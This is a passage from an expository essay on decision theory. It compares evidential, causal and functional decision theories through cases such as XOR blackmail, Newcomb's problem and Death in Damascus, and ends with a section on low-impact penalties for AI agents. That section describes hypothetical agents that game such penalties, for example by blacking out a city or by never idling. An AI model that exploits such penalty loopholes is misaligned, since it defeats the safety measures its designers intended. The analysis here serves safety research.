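Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the main fault in evidential reasoning is its reliance on irrelevant correlations, rather than the fact that some conditional probabilities are undefined. Even when they are defined, these probabilities can reflect correlations with whatever would in fact have caused the act, which are irrelevant to what would happen if the agent chose it. The homeowner's slips introduce the same kind of correlation. If the predictor foresees them, the small probability of paying comes mostly from owners whose houses have no termites.

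A very broad prior doesn't remove the difficulty. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version that uses such a prior to predict its acts and observations jointly. Every sequence of acts and observations gets some probability, so no act has probability zero. But hypotheses gain weight when they predict the acts well, so the agent's acts also affect its beliefs about its environment.

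Wyeth and Hutter test this in a trivial environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and gets that number as its reward. They prove that, for some sequence of acts, the agent's predictions never settle on this pattern. The proof lets an adversary choose the acts, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also show that rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to one lets it learn any deterministic environment of this kind.

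### Exploring at random

An agent that faces the same problem many times can learn about unlikely acts by trying them. It might choose at random on 1% of rounds and score each act by its average result. In the $5 and $10 problem, the agent learns what the $10 note is worth the first time it takes that note.

In XOR blackmail, random exploration can mislead an agent. abramdemski assumes a perfect predictor, which foresees even the agent's random choices. Under the rule for sending the letter, an agent that receives it then faces a disaster if and only if it refuses to pay. An evidential agent therefore pays, even if it knows its own policy. A causal agent refuses if its causal graph has no arrow from the payment to the disaster. But if it had to learn the effects of its acts from these random trials, it would conclude that paying prevents disasters.

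Some exploration rules make the agent do whatever it is almost certain it won't do. Suppose such a rule applies when the agent is more than 99% sure it won't take an action, and disasters happen on one round in 10,000. If the agent always paid, it would receive the letter on nearly every round and soon become more than 99% sure of paying. The rule would then make it refuse. The predictor foresees this and stops sending the letter unless there is a disaster. The agent keeps most of its money, but only because its confidence that it would pay triggered the rule.

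Kokotajlo objected to exploration because the result of an act can depend on the reason for it. If an agent betrays a partner because of a random draw, the partner may forgive it and cooperate again. The agent then concludes that betrayal is harmless, although the partner wouldn't forgive a deliberate one. abramdemski agreed but still suspected that exploration reveals something about how to reason about acts one doesn't take.

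Exploration can also mislead when nobody foresees or responds to it. In a story from *Two Notions of Best Response*, a wizard curses the player with 80% probability on even-numbered turns and 50% on odd-numbered ones. Eating a toad weakens the curse but is unpleasant. For example, a player who doesn't eat a toad might get 1 if uncursed and 0 if cursed, while a player who does might get 0.9 if uncursed and 0.1 if cursed.

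| | Eat the toad | Don't eat it |
|---|---|---|
| Even turns | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Odd turns | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All turns, weighted by how often the player does each | 0.34 | about 0.50 |

On even turns, the player eats the toad except when it explores, which is rare. On odd turns, the player is indifferent and eats it half the time. Nearly all the turns on which the player doesn't eat the toad are therefore odd ones, when the curse is less common. Because the turn number is a confounder, like the smoking lesion, a player who pools all the results concludes that it is better not to eat the toad, although eating it is at least as good on every turn.

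### Knowing whether exploration will occur

*An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes a test for agents that explore. The agent predicts what will happen given each available act. The environment usually selects the act with the highest expected utility according to these predictions, but occasionally selects an exploratory act. The agent is scored partly on the utility it gets and partly on how accurately it predicted the outcome of the selected act. The agent also receives a prior that correctly describes its own behaviour and an observation that may reveal whether exploration is about to occur.

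An agent that ignores the observation can calculate conditional probabilities from the prior, because exploration gives every act a positive probability. But the observation may also contain useful facts, such as which of two notes is counterfeit. If the agent uses the observation and learns from it that it won't explore, some acts have probability zero again. The same thing happens if an early stage of an agent's reasoning decides whether to explore and later stages can work out what it decided.

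One commenter called exploration a hack and thought that an agent should instead rely on the uncertainty it naturally has before it finishes thinking, when it might still find a good argument for any option. Another asked why algorithms that repeatedly choose among slot machines then rely on exploration. The reply was that trying a machine provides information for later rounds, whereas exploration in a one-off choice only makes the conditional probabilities well defined.

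### Conditional oracles

A *conditional oracle* is an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. An evidential agent can ask it which of two acts success is more probable conditional on, and then perform that act. The answer affects what the agent does, and what the agent does affects which answer is correct, so the two have to be consistent.

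If an act has probability zero, any answer about it is consistent. To exclude arbitrary answers, one considers cases in which the oracle has at least a small chance of giving each possible combination of answers. In these cases the agent sometimes performs each act, so every question has a correct answer. The oracle may give only answers that are limits of such cases, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable answers exist.

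This solves the $5 and $10 problem. Whenever the agent has any chance of taking the $10, taking it is better, and this remains true in the limit as that chance shrinks to zero. The belief that the agent will certainly take the $5 is consistent, but it isn't the limit of any such case. Game theorists use a similar test, called *trembling-hand perfection*, to reject equilibria that fail when players have a small chance of making mistakes.

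With more than two acts, the construction can still fail. Suppose an agent can accept 0 or continue at the first stage, and can choose 1/2 or 1 at the second. In the limit, it may always continue and then choose 1/2. This can happen if, in the cases leading up to the limit, the agent is more likely to stop at 0 when it would choose 1 at the second stage. Its second-stage choice is then a response to a threat that has probability zero in the limit.

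The oracle does not settle XOR blackmail either. If the predictor can see the answers the agent receives, it foresees every variation in the agent's act, so the agent pays. If the variations are hidden from the predictor, they work like unforeseen slips, and the agent refuses.

### Learners whose environment responds to them

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (NeurIPS 2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied learning algorithms in environments that respond to the learner's policy, which gives the probability of each act. They suggest self-driving cars as an example, since other drivers may cut in front of a car that they know to be cautious. A car that drove aggressively on random days wouldn't discover this disadvantage of caution if other drivers didn't know which days those were.

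The learners in the study estimate the future reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to p, the probability that the learner takes one box. The average rewards are:

```
taking one box:            10p

taking both boxes:         10p + 5

following the policy:       5p + 5
```

Taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, whatever p is. The learner can therefore settle only on always taking both, which earns 5, although always taking one would earn 10. If the predictor instead forecast each act with a fixed accuracy, this would be an ordinary problem for these algorithms, and a learner could discover that one-boxing earns more if the forecasts were accurate enough. Similarly, a learner would come to refuse a blackmailer who responded only to its policy, but would come to pay one who foresaw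 each act.

The main theorem applies to learners that eventually choose the acts with the highest estimated reward and whose estimates become accurate if their policy settles. Such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which is one that chooses only acts with the highest expected reward given that the learner follows that policy. Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy exists if the rewards and the environment's responses change continuously with the policy.

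A learner that stops exploring has to meet only a weaker condition, that all the acts it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always selects the same act meets this condition. The theorem therefore allows the learner to settle on one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but also on taking the $5 note in the $5 and $10 problem.

Even when a ratifiable policy exists, the learner may not reach it. In a symmetrical version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An *ε-greedy* learner chooses the act with the highest estimate except when it occasionally explores, so it can't mix evenly and never settles. *Softmax* learners can mix more smoothly because their probability of choosing each act depends on the estimates, and they gradually concentrate on the best act. In a version where the traveller gets 5 instead of 0 if Death finds her in Aleppo, simulated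 softmax learners reliably reached the ratifiable policy of choosing Aleppo two-thirds of the time, as long as they concentrated slowly enough.

Softmax learners can fail too. Bell and colleagues constructed a *Repellor Problem* with three acts, in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each act a third of the time. They prove that the learner almost surely never settles, because its estimates move it away from this policy whenever it gets close.

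A learner's policy can keep changing even when the share of rounds on which it has taken each act settles down. Bell and colleagues show that if a learner increasingly commits to one act at a time, all acts with a lasting share must be equally good when the learner always takes them. But the shares may not settle either. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, with a loss scoring −10 and a win scoring 1, ε-greedy learners swung between the three acts in ever longer cycles. Bell and colleagues believe the swings never end, but haven't proved it.

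The more recent paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) evaluates policies directly. Its agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across a set of hypotheses. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent keeps a record of the reward it expected in them. This helps its later choices agree with its original ranking of policies, much as in updateless choice. The agent finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, but the implementation covers only simple problems with finitely many outcomes, and the agent relies on a model of the type of environment it is in.

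*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own acts and choose as EDT recommends. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent cooperates because its choice is evidence of what the copy will do. An agent's predictions converge to the truth if its hypotheses contain the true description of the world, including the agent itself. Under this condition, such agents approach an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal given its own beliefs. But this convergence applies to what actually happens, so it doesn't by itself correct a false belief about an act the agent never performs.

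## Causal and functional decision theory and their costs

A causal agent refuses to pay the blackmailer whatever it believes about slips or exploration, because CDT has no penalty based on correlation. But that penalty is sometimes a useful warning. An agent that ignores what its own act indicates can also pay for nothing, and may even take a bet it is sure to lose.

### Death in Damascus

In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, a traveller can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death will be in the city named in his appointment book. The book was completed weeks ago and almost certainly names the city she will choose. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco gives survival a value of 10 and death 0. The traveller starts out 60% confident that the book names Damascus, so CDT scores Damascus at 4 and Aleppo at 6.

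As she heads for Aleppo, she becomes more confident that she will arrive there, and therefore that Death will be there too. Her causal scores are approximately:

```
U(Aleppo)   = 10 × [1 − Pr(she goes to Aleppo)]

U(Damascus) = 10 × Pr(she goes to Aleppo)
```

Once she is more than 50% sure of reaching Aleppo, CDT favours Damascus. If she turns back, it soon favours Aleppo again.

Suppose that going to Aleppo requires a fare of 1. A causal agent who acts at once on her initial beliefs still scores Aleppo above Damascus, 5 to 4, so she pays the fare, and Death almost certainly meets her there. An evidential agent scores Damascus at about 0 and Aleppo at about −1, so she goes to Damascus and dies without paying the fare. A causal agent who deliberates until the two scores tie still has nearly an even chance of paying it.

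In Ahmed's 2014 version, the traveller can pay a small fee to let a coin toss decide where she goes, and Death can't predict how the coin will land. Tossing it raises her chance of survival from almost nothing to 50%. But a causal agent who is undecided already gives herself a 50% chance of surviving in either city, so she sees no reason to pay.

Schwarz replies in *Dicing with death*, a blog post, that CDT leaves the traveller undecided between the cities, so something other than deliberation has to break the tie. How well she does depends on whether Death can foresee that too. With a fee of d, he gives these averages:

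| Death can foresee | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's story belongs in the third row. Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't really recommend indecision there, because an undecided traveller who knows that Death can foresee the tie-break expects to die, so any definite choice looks better to her. But if she becomes certain that she will toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks better still, since it saves the fee. CDT then endorses no choice. Schwarz finds this less strange if the fee is the loss of both arms. If the fee is one penny, it's hard to accept that a theory of rational choice can't recommend the coin. He suggests that a further rule could rank the states that CDT doesn't endorse, and deciding to toss would come first.

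### Egan's cases

Andy Egan's 2007 cases raise a similar problem without a predictor. In one, the Murder Lesion, shooting is evidence of a lesion that makes people miss. In another, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them and is nearly sure he isn't one, but he believes that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose pressing is worth 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. If he gives himself a 1% chance of being a psychopath, pressing has a causal score of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. If 95% of people who would press are psychopaths, pressing has an evidential score of 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5, so under EDT he should not press.

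Pressing the button would kill Paul if he were a psychopath, whereas refusing the blackmailer in XOR blackmail does not cause termites. Paul's inclination to press is evidence about what pressing would do to him, but CDT's first calculation omits that evidence.

As with the Murder Lesion, Joyce replies that Paul should take the evidence into account before he acts. Paul can start by giving himself a 1% chance of being a psychopath only if he is almost certain that he won't press. By the time he thinks he is about 10% likely to press, the causal score for pressing has dropped to zero, the same as for not pressing. Joyce's approach improves CDT's advice but still allows Paul to press, in which case he will probably die. Arntzenius avoids recommending either act by holding that decision theory determines how confident agents should be that they will perform each act, not which act they should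 perform.

Some philosophers accept two-boxing but reject CDT's advice to press. Ahmed argued in 2012 that these two judgements can't both be right if rational preferences are transitive, meaning that a rational person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

### Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

Ahmed also proposes bets about determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment describes an agent who is certain that determinism is true. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and her winnings depend on P, the claim that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws require her to keep it down.

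| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

If she raises her arm, P is false and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. But she can't affect the past or the laws of nature, so a causal agent assigns P the same probability, p, whether or not she raises her arm. The expected payoff in dollars is 11p − 1 for raising it and 11p − 10 for keeping it down. CDT therefore recommends raising it, although she knows that this will lose her $1.

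The second bet is on L, a deterministic theory of the laws of nature that the agent is confident is true. She can assert or deny L, and gets 1 if what she says is true. Asserting L seems right. However, the best-known form of CDT evaluates each act by what would happen if she performed it. On David Lewis's account of such conditionals, we keep the past almost entirely as it was and allow a tiny violation of the laws to bring the act about.

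Suppose L is true and, together with the past, determines that she will assert it. If she had denied L with the same past, L would have been false and her denial correct. Now suppose L is true and, together with the past, determines that she will deny it. If she had asserted L with the same past, L would have been false and her assertion wrong. Denying L therefore scores at least as well as asserting it, however strong her evidence for L.

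One could instead hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. CDT then gives the right answer to both bets, but Kment describes a third bet that it gets wrong. This bet has the same payoffs as the first, but P is now the proposition that the laws, *whatever they are*, together with yesterday's actual state, require a lowered arm.

Joyce has defended CDT's advice in a version of the first bet where the agent is confident, but not certain, that determinism is true. He argues that if determinism is true, the agent has only one possible act and faces no real choice, so she should evaluate her acts on the assumption that it is false. Kment objects with a more direct bet. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, someone almost certain of determinism should bet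 against it to win the dollar.

Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson proposed ignoring any outcome that the agent is certain would require breaking the laws. In the first bet, this removes the $10 prize for raising the arm and the $10 loss for keeping it down. Kment adds to the bet a coin that was tossed yesterday and had a 40% chance of landing heads. Raising the arm wins $1 if P is true *or* the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if P is true *and* the coin landed tails. Each act can win or lose without breaking any law, so there is no outcome to ignore. CDT scores raising the arm at 0.6p + 0.4 and keeping it down at 0.6p, but the actual chances of winning are 40% and 60%, respectively.

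### Kment's mixture of the two theories

Kment traces the mistake to the idea that an agent should choose the act with the best effects. He thinks the agent should instead hold fixed every fact her decision does not affect, and evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. In the first bet, raising the arm is compatible with those facts only if P is false, so raising it scores −$1 and keeping it down scores $1.

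This leads to a mixture of EDT and CDT. Let d be the probability, assuming that act A is possible, that facts unaffected by the decision settle whether she does A. Kment's score is then:

```
score(A) = d × V(A, if they settle it) + (1 − d) × U(A, if they do not)
```

An agent who is certain that those facts determine what she does follows EDT, and an agent who is certain that they don't determine it follows CDT. In Newcomb's problem, the first agent takes one box because its expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. The second agent takes both boxes, for an expected payoff of $501,000 rather than $500,000 if the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty.

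An obvious objection is that the advice changes too suddenly. Suppose an agent thinks the past makes one of her acts 99% likely, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. Her scores stay at $500,000 and $501,000 until she becomes certain that the past settles her act, when they jump. Kment replies that her probability of a full box, assuming that a given act is possible, jumps at the same point. This explains the jump in her scores only to someone who already accepts that this is the probability to use.

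With even odds on the opaque box, Kment's formula recommends one-boxing once d exceeds about 0.1%. If the homeowner is otherwise undecided, it recommends paying the blackmailer at about the same level of d. The theory was designed to avoid CDT's losing bets, but it brings back EDT's needless payment for anyone who takes determinism even slightly seriously.

### Fusco's answer to Elga

Fusco defends CDT against a version of these problems by Adam Elga. An agent is confident in a deterministic theory, D. H says that the universe began in a state from which D predicts that she will raise her hand. She may face either of two problems:

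1. Raising her hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false.
2. She gets a large prize if H is true, and keeping her hand down adds a small sum whether or not it is true.

Elga thinks she should raise her hand in the first problem. The second is a Newcomb problem, so a causal theorist says she should keep it down. Let Pr_up and Pr_down be her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand or keeps it down. Elga proves that no pair of these functions supports both choices, if they rule out the combinations that D makes impossible:

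```
Pr_down(not D) < Pr_up(D)         needed to raise it in problem 1

Pr_up(D)       ≤ Pr_up(H)         hand up and D true requires H

Pr_up(H)       ≤ Pr_down(H)       needed to keep it down in problem 2,
                                  however small the extra sum

Pr_down(H)     ≤ Pr_down(not D)   hand down and H true requires D false
```

Together, these lines imply that Pr_down(not D) is less than itself.

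Fusco replies that the agent may have different probabilities in the two problems by the time she acts. The prizes affect which act she leans towards, and that affects what she thinks D predicts. Imagine someone in Hoboken, New Jersey, who is 75% sure she will stay and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it forecast that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it forecast that she would go. Staying has a causal score of $7.50 and going has one of $3.75, so she leans towards staying and becomes surer that the money is in Hoboken. In another problem, she starts with the same beliefs, but the predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it forecast that she would stay, and a separate $5 is waiting in Secaucus. She gains $5 by going whatever the forecast was, so she leans towards going.

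When an agent faces both of Elga's problems at once, Fusco adds up the prizes and treats the combination as a third problem, in which neither act necessarily dominates. Fusco also allows an agent to move towards an act that looks worse at first, provided it looks best once the agent is certain of doing it. Someone in Hoboken could then go to Secaucus for the $15.

This answers Elga's proof, but it doesn't help with Ahmed's bet on the past. In that bet, raising the arm scores $9 more whatever the agent believes, so deliberation only makes her more certain that she will raise it and lose the dollar.

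### Extracting money from causal decision theorists

These bets on determinism need no predictor, but nobody has much reason to offer them. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe an offer that would be profitable to make. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

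She left at most one box empty, so the buyer must think at least one of them has a 50% or better chance of holding the $3. If he follows CDT, he uses that probability and buys. But whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing money:

```
causal score of the better box:   at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = +$0.50

average result of buying a box:   0.25 × $3 − $1         = −$0.25
```

EDT uses the second figure and recommends buying neither box. A causal buyer agrees with it as soon as he has bought one.

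The loss becomes certain if the buyer can pay to avoid the offer. Suppose the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer him the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's offer for $0.20. A causal buyer knows that if he doesn't pay, he will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

A causal theorist might answer that the buyer could make himself unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the seller only needs an accuracy above 50% if she adjusts the prize. At 55%, for example, she can put in $2.10. The causal buyer then values one box at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys is worth $0.945 on average. Ordinary people are this predictable at rock-paper-scissors, and anyone who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

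Tossing a coin could help, but CDT never strictly prefers it to buying the better box. The seller can also discourage it by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin.

A second defence is that the loss on Monday is another case of inconsistency over time, which both theories display in other problems. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that in those problems something happens between the two choices. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the predictor makes its forecast, and a commitment made after that can no longer influence the boxes, whereas nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. Even if that defence succeeded, the buyer would still lose money on average from Tuesday's offer alone.

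They also consider three changes to CDT. A ratifiability requirement doesn't help a predictable buyer, because buying either box makes the other look better and buying neither makes both look good. Choosing a whole policy in advance avoids the $0.20 fee, but doesn't prevent the purchase when there is only one decision. A more promising change lets the buyer keep several probability distributions and judge each act by the one that makes it look worst. For each box, some distribution makes it likely to be empty, so he declines both. He can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since that is $1,000 better on every distribution. However, he may turn down both of two complementary bets even when any single distribution would make at least one of them favourable.

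### How functional decision theory works

Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps CDT's idea of intervention but applies it to the output of the agent's decision procedure rather than to the act. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to display 7336, but both displays depend on the same sum. If we imagine one working calculator giving a different answer, we have to imagine the other giving it too.

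An FDT agent chooses as follows:

1. It represents its decision procedure as a fixed mathematical function that takes beliefs and observations and returns an act.
2. It draws a graph showing what depends on that function's output. This includes its own act, but also any accurate prediction of the act and any copy of the agent.
3. For each available act, it sets the output to that act, changes everything that depends on the output, and leaves everything else alone.
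4. It calculates the expected utility of each resulting scenario and performs the act with the highest.

In symbols, with x for what the agent has observed:

```
CDT:  maximise  E[ u | do(act = a), observation = x ]

FDT:  maximise  E[ u | do(output on input x = a) ]
```

A causal agent conditions on its observation x, while an FDT agent uses x only to decide which output to set, so the observation can change when the output does.

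| Problem | What depends on the output | What does not | FDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | The forecast and the opaque box | The $1,000 | Take one box |
| Smoking lesion | Whether the agent smokes | The lesion | Smoke |
| XOR blackmail | The forecast and whether the letter comes | The termites | Refuse |
| Death in Damascus | The appointment book | The fare | Avoid the fare |
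| The seller's two boxes | The forecast and which box is empty | The price | Buy neither |

In Newcomb's problem, setting the output of the agent's decision procedure also changes the forecast, which matches that output with 99% probability, so FDT gives each act the same score as EDT does. In XOR blackmail, the homeowner sets what she would do if she read the letter. This affects whether she gets one but not the probability of termites, so refusing saves her money on average.

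FDT therefore counts only the correlations that come from the decision procedure. Causal theorists object that one-boxing is still a dominated act. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that dominance depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine a different act. If we let the prediction change with the act, as FDT does, two-boxing no longer dominates.

### Supposing the impossible

The third step in FDT's procedure has no accepted definition. If the agent's procedure returns "refuse", then "this procedure returns *pay*" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 3159". To evaluate paying, the agent must suppose that this false statement is true and work out what else would be different.

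Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by assuming that someone supplies a graph showing what depends on the output. CDT also needs a graph, but Pearl has explained how to learn causal graphs from observation and experiment. Nobody has explained how to learn which things depend on mathematical facts, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

Defenders of functional decision theory regard the difficulty of reasoning about logically impossible outputs as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false before they know whether it is, and that an agent only has to answer narrow questions, such as how a prediction of its act would change. However, an agent that has worked out its own output knows that any other output is impossible, while the mathematician doesn't yet know whether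 her supposition is.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives three reasons to think the difficulty goes deeper.

- **Anything follows from a contradiction.** In ordinary mathematical reasoning, supposing that FDT gives an output it doesn't give would imply that the opaque box is full, that it is empty, and that it contains a round square.
- **The probabilities may be incoherent.** While supposing the false output, the agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, so the agent's probabilities no longer obey the usual laws. Yudkowsky and Soares want to use Joyce's representation theorem, which assumes that they do.
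- **It is unclear how far the change spreads.** If FDT gave a different answer to one problem, would it also give different answers to others? If so, an agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

He asks why the agent shouldn't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who pays", which is false but not impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They object that the predictor models the agent's *actual* function. For the prediction to change as well, the agent must imagine how the predictor would act if the actual function behaved differently, which again means supposing something impossible.

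### Schwarz's other criticisms

Schwarz also rejects some of FDT's recommendations. Suppose you have a secret that would ruin you, and you can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1. You will never face a similar threat again, so refusing won't deter anyone. Under FDT, you should refuse, because agents who would refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant once you are being blackmailed. Paying prevents the loss here, unlike in the termite case.

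In another of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, although his decision can't affect whether he was born.

A commenter, artifax, replied that the case can't arise if predictions are perfect, because the blackmailer would never threaten someone who follows FDT. If predictions are imperfect, artifax argued, the case can arise but is rare, and FDT does better overall. Schwarz answered that he had imperfect predictors in mind. He accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, though he saw no such advantage in the case of the father and son. He thought a better test was how well each theory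 handles a given problem, however the agent came to face it, so the two sides were comparing different groups, as with the homeowners.

A reader quoted another reply from LessWrong, that the person facing the blackmailer might be only a hypothetical version of himself and that refusing would make this likely. Schwarz said he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could change that.

Schwarz also disputes that we need FDT to build agents that resist threats or cooperate. A causal agent that takes pride in defying blackmailers will refuse to pay, and one that cares about its twin will cooperate with it in a prisoner's dilemma. But this changes what the agent wants, and a selfish causal agent would still submit to blackmail.

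### Work from 2025 and 2026

Meulemans and colleagues present their theory of agents that predict their own acts as a way to get some of FDT's benefits without impossible suppositions. The theory needs only ordinary conditional probabilities. But such an agent conditions on its next act, so it would still pay the blackmailer after receiving the letter if it gave both paying and refusing positive probability and trusted the predictor.

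*When to take one box, when to take two* defends CDT with a series of cases between the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem. Nearly everyone accepts CDT's advice to smoke when the lesion affects only a person's desires. In the next case, the lesion affects the person's decision rule. CDT still recommends smoking, and the paper argues that FDT should too, since what other people with the same rule do makes no difference to the smoker. Anyone who favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem must then say where in the series CDT first goes wrong.

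*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) addresses the lack of an agreed measure of success for decision theories. Sjölander defines EDT and CDT with structural equations, which express each variable as a function of its causes, and proposes a *personal decision theory*, which tells an agent to choose the act that would give it the most utility according to its own model. To compare theories, he imagines making a whole population follow each one, for example through education, and asks how well people would do. He proves that his theory is optimal by this measure under certain assumptions. If all homeowners were made to follow the same rule for the blackmailer's letter, they would do better by refusing than by paying, but an evidentialist who judges the act only after the letter arrives would dispute this measure.

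## Penalties written into artificial agents

If designers write a penalty based on conditional probabilities into an artificial agent's goal, the penalty can lower an act's score for harm that the act doesn't cause, and it is undefined if one of the conditions has probability zero. Making the agent follow CDT instead of EDT doesn't help, because the correlation is part of the agent's goal. Both faults came up in 2014 and 2015, in proposals for agents that would have few side effects and agents that would let people shut them down.

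### The low-impact penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted a very powerful AI to be safe even if it had a crude goal. An AI that wants only to make paperclips might seize the world's resources to make more of them. They proposed that it should instead maximise:

```
U = u − μR
```

Here u measures success at the original goal, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets how much that change counts. To find R, they compare the world given that the AI is on with the world given that it never comes on. Let X be the event that a start signal reaches the AI. They describe each possible world w by a long list of values, V_w, which might include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their formulas for R is:

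```
R = max_w | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not-X) |
```

R is the largest gap between the two probabilities of any one list. If the only entry were whether the stock market falls today, and the AI's presence raised the probability of a fall from 10% to 30%, R would be 0.2.

Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to use millions or billions of variables, so that an AI couldn't gain power without disturbing some of them. But with this formula, extra variables can hide a change. Suppose there are 20 variables, each as random as a coin toss, which makes about a million equally likely lists. An AI that took control of ten variables would raise the probability of some lists from about one in a million to only 1 in 1,024, so R would be about 0.001. Comparing *sets* of lists would solve this, because the AI would have raised the probability of the set of lists that match its choices from about 0.001 to 1.

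The formula also requires not-X to have a positive probability. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore send the start signal along a noisy wire, for example through an unstable gas that could interrupt it. The chance of interruption can be tiny, because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how probable its condition is. They use conditional probability for simplicity, but mention in a footnote that a causal or counterfactual version may better measure the consequences of X rather than what X is evidence of.

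If only random noise in the gas can stop the signal, the two versions agree, because the noise isn't evidence of anything else. But if an equally rare city-wide blackout would also stop the signal, the probability of a blackout that day, given not-X, is about one half. An AI that came on would then have a reason to black out the city half the time, to make the world resemble the baseline. In a causal version, the blackout would keep its usual tiny probability in the baseline.

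Zero probabilities also arise in another of their schemes, in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, aim a laser at an asteroid. Each supplies one coordinate and keeps its impact low on the assumption that the other is off. This works only if neither can observe the other. A robot that can see Bob working has to assume that he is off, which its own evidence rules out, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect its behaviour to become undefined.

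### A maintenance agent

Suppose a designer applies the same subtraction to an agent's everyday acts. A maintenance agent can run diagnostics on a machine or stay idle, and it mostly runs them when faults are likely. The diagnostics neither cause nor prevent faults. Worn parts cause a fault on half of days, and sound parts never do.

| | Diagnose | Idle |
|---|---|---|
| Worn parts | 400 days, 200 faults | 50 days, 25 faults |
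| Sound parts | 100 days, no faults | 450 days, no faults |
| All days | 500 days, 200 faults (40%) | 500 days, 25 faults (5%) |

The penalty for running diagnostics is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. If diagnostics are worth 1 and μ is 10, running them scores 1 − 3.5 = −2.5 and staying idle scores zero. The agent therefore stops running diagnostics, and faults remain as common as before.

An intervention sets the act without changing the probability of worn parts, which is 45% over the 1,000 days:

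```
P(fault | do(diagnose)) = 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0 = 0.225

P(fault | do(idle))     = 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0 = 0.225
```

The penalty is now zero. The difference matters even more if diagnostics help. Suppose they halve the number of faults on days with worn parts. The conditional penalty is still 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, although running diagnostics every day would cut the overall fault rate from 22.5% to 11.25%. (An absolute difference, as in R, would penalise this improvement too, so the designer should count only increases.)

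Now suppose the agent runs diagnostics every day. It has no idle days, so P(fault | idle) is 0/0 and the penalty is undefined. If the software enters zero for the missing baseline, the agent gets a penalty of 0.225 for faults it didn't cause. If the software skips the comparison, there is no penalty, so an agent whose diagnostics do break machines could escape it by running them every day.

The causal baseline still has a value, but to calculate it the agent needs to know how often worn parts fail when it stays idle. That figure could come from the manufacturer's tests, or from a device that makes the agent idle on a few random days. About 45% of those days would have worn parts, so the estimated baseline would be 22.5%. The days must be random because if the agent idled only on public holidays, when nobody used the machine, the estimate would be zero.

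### Denominators near zero

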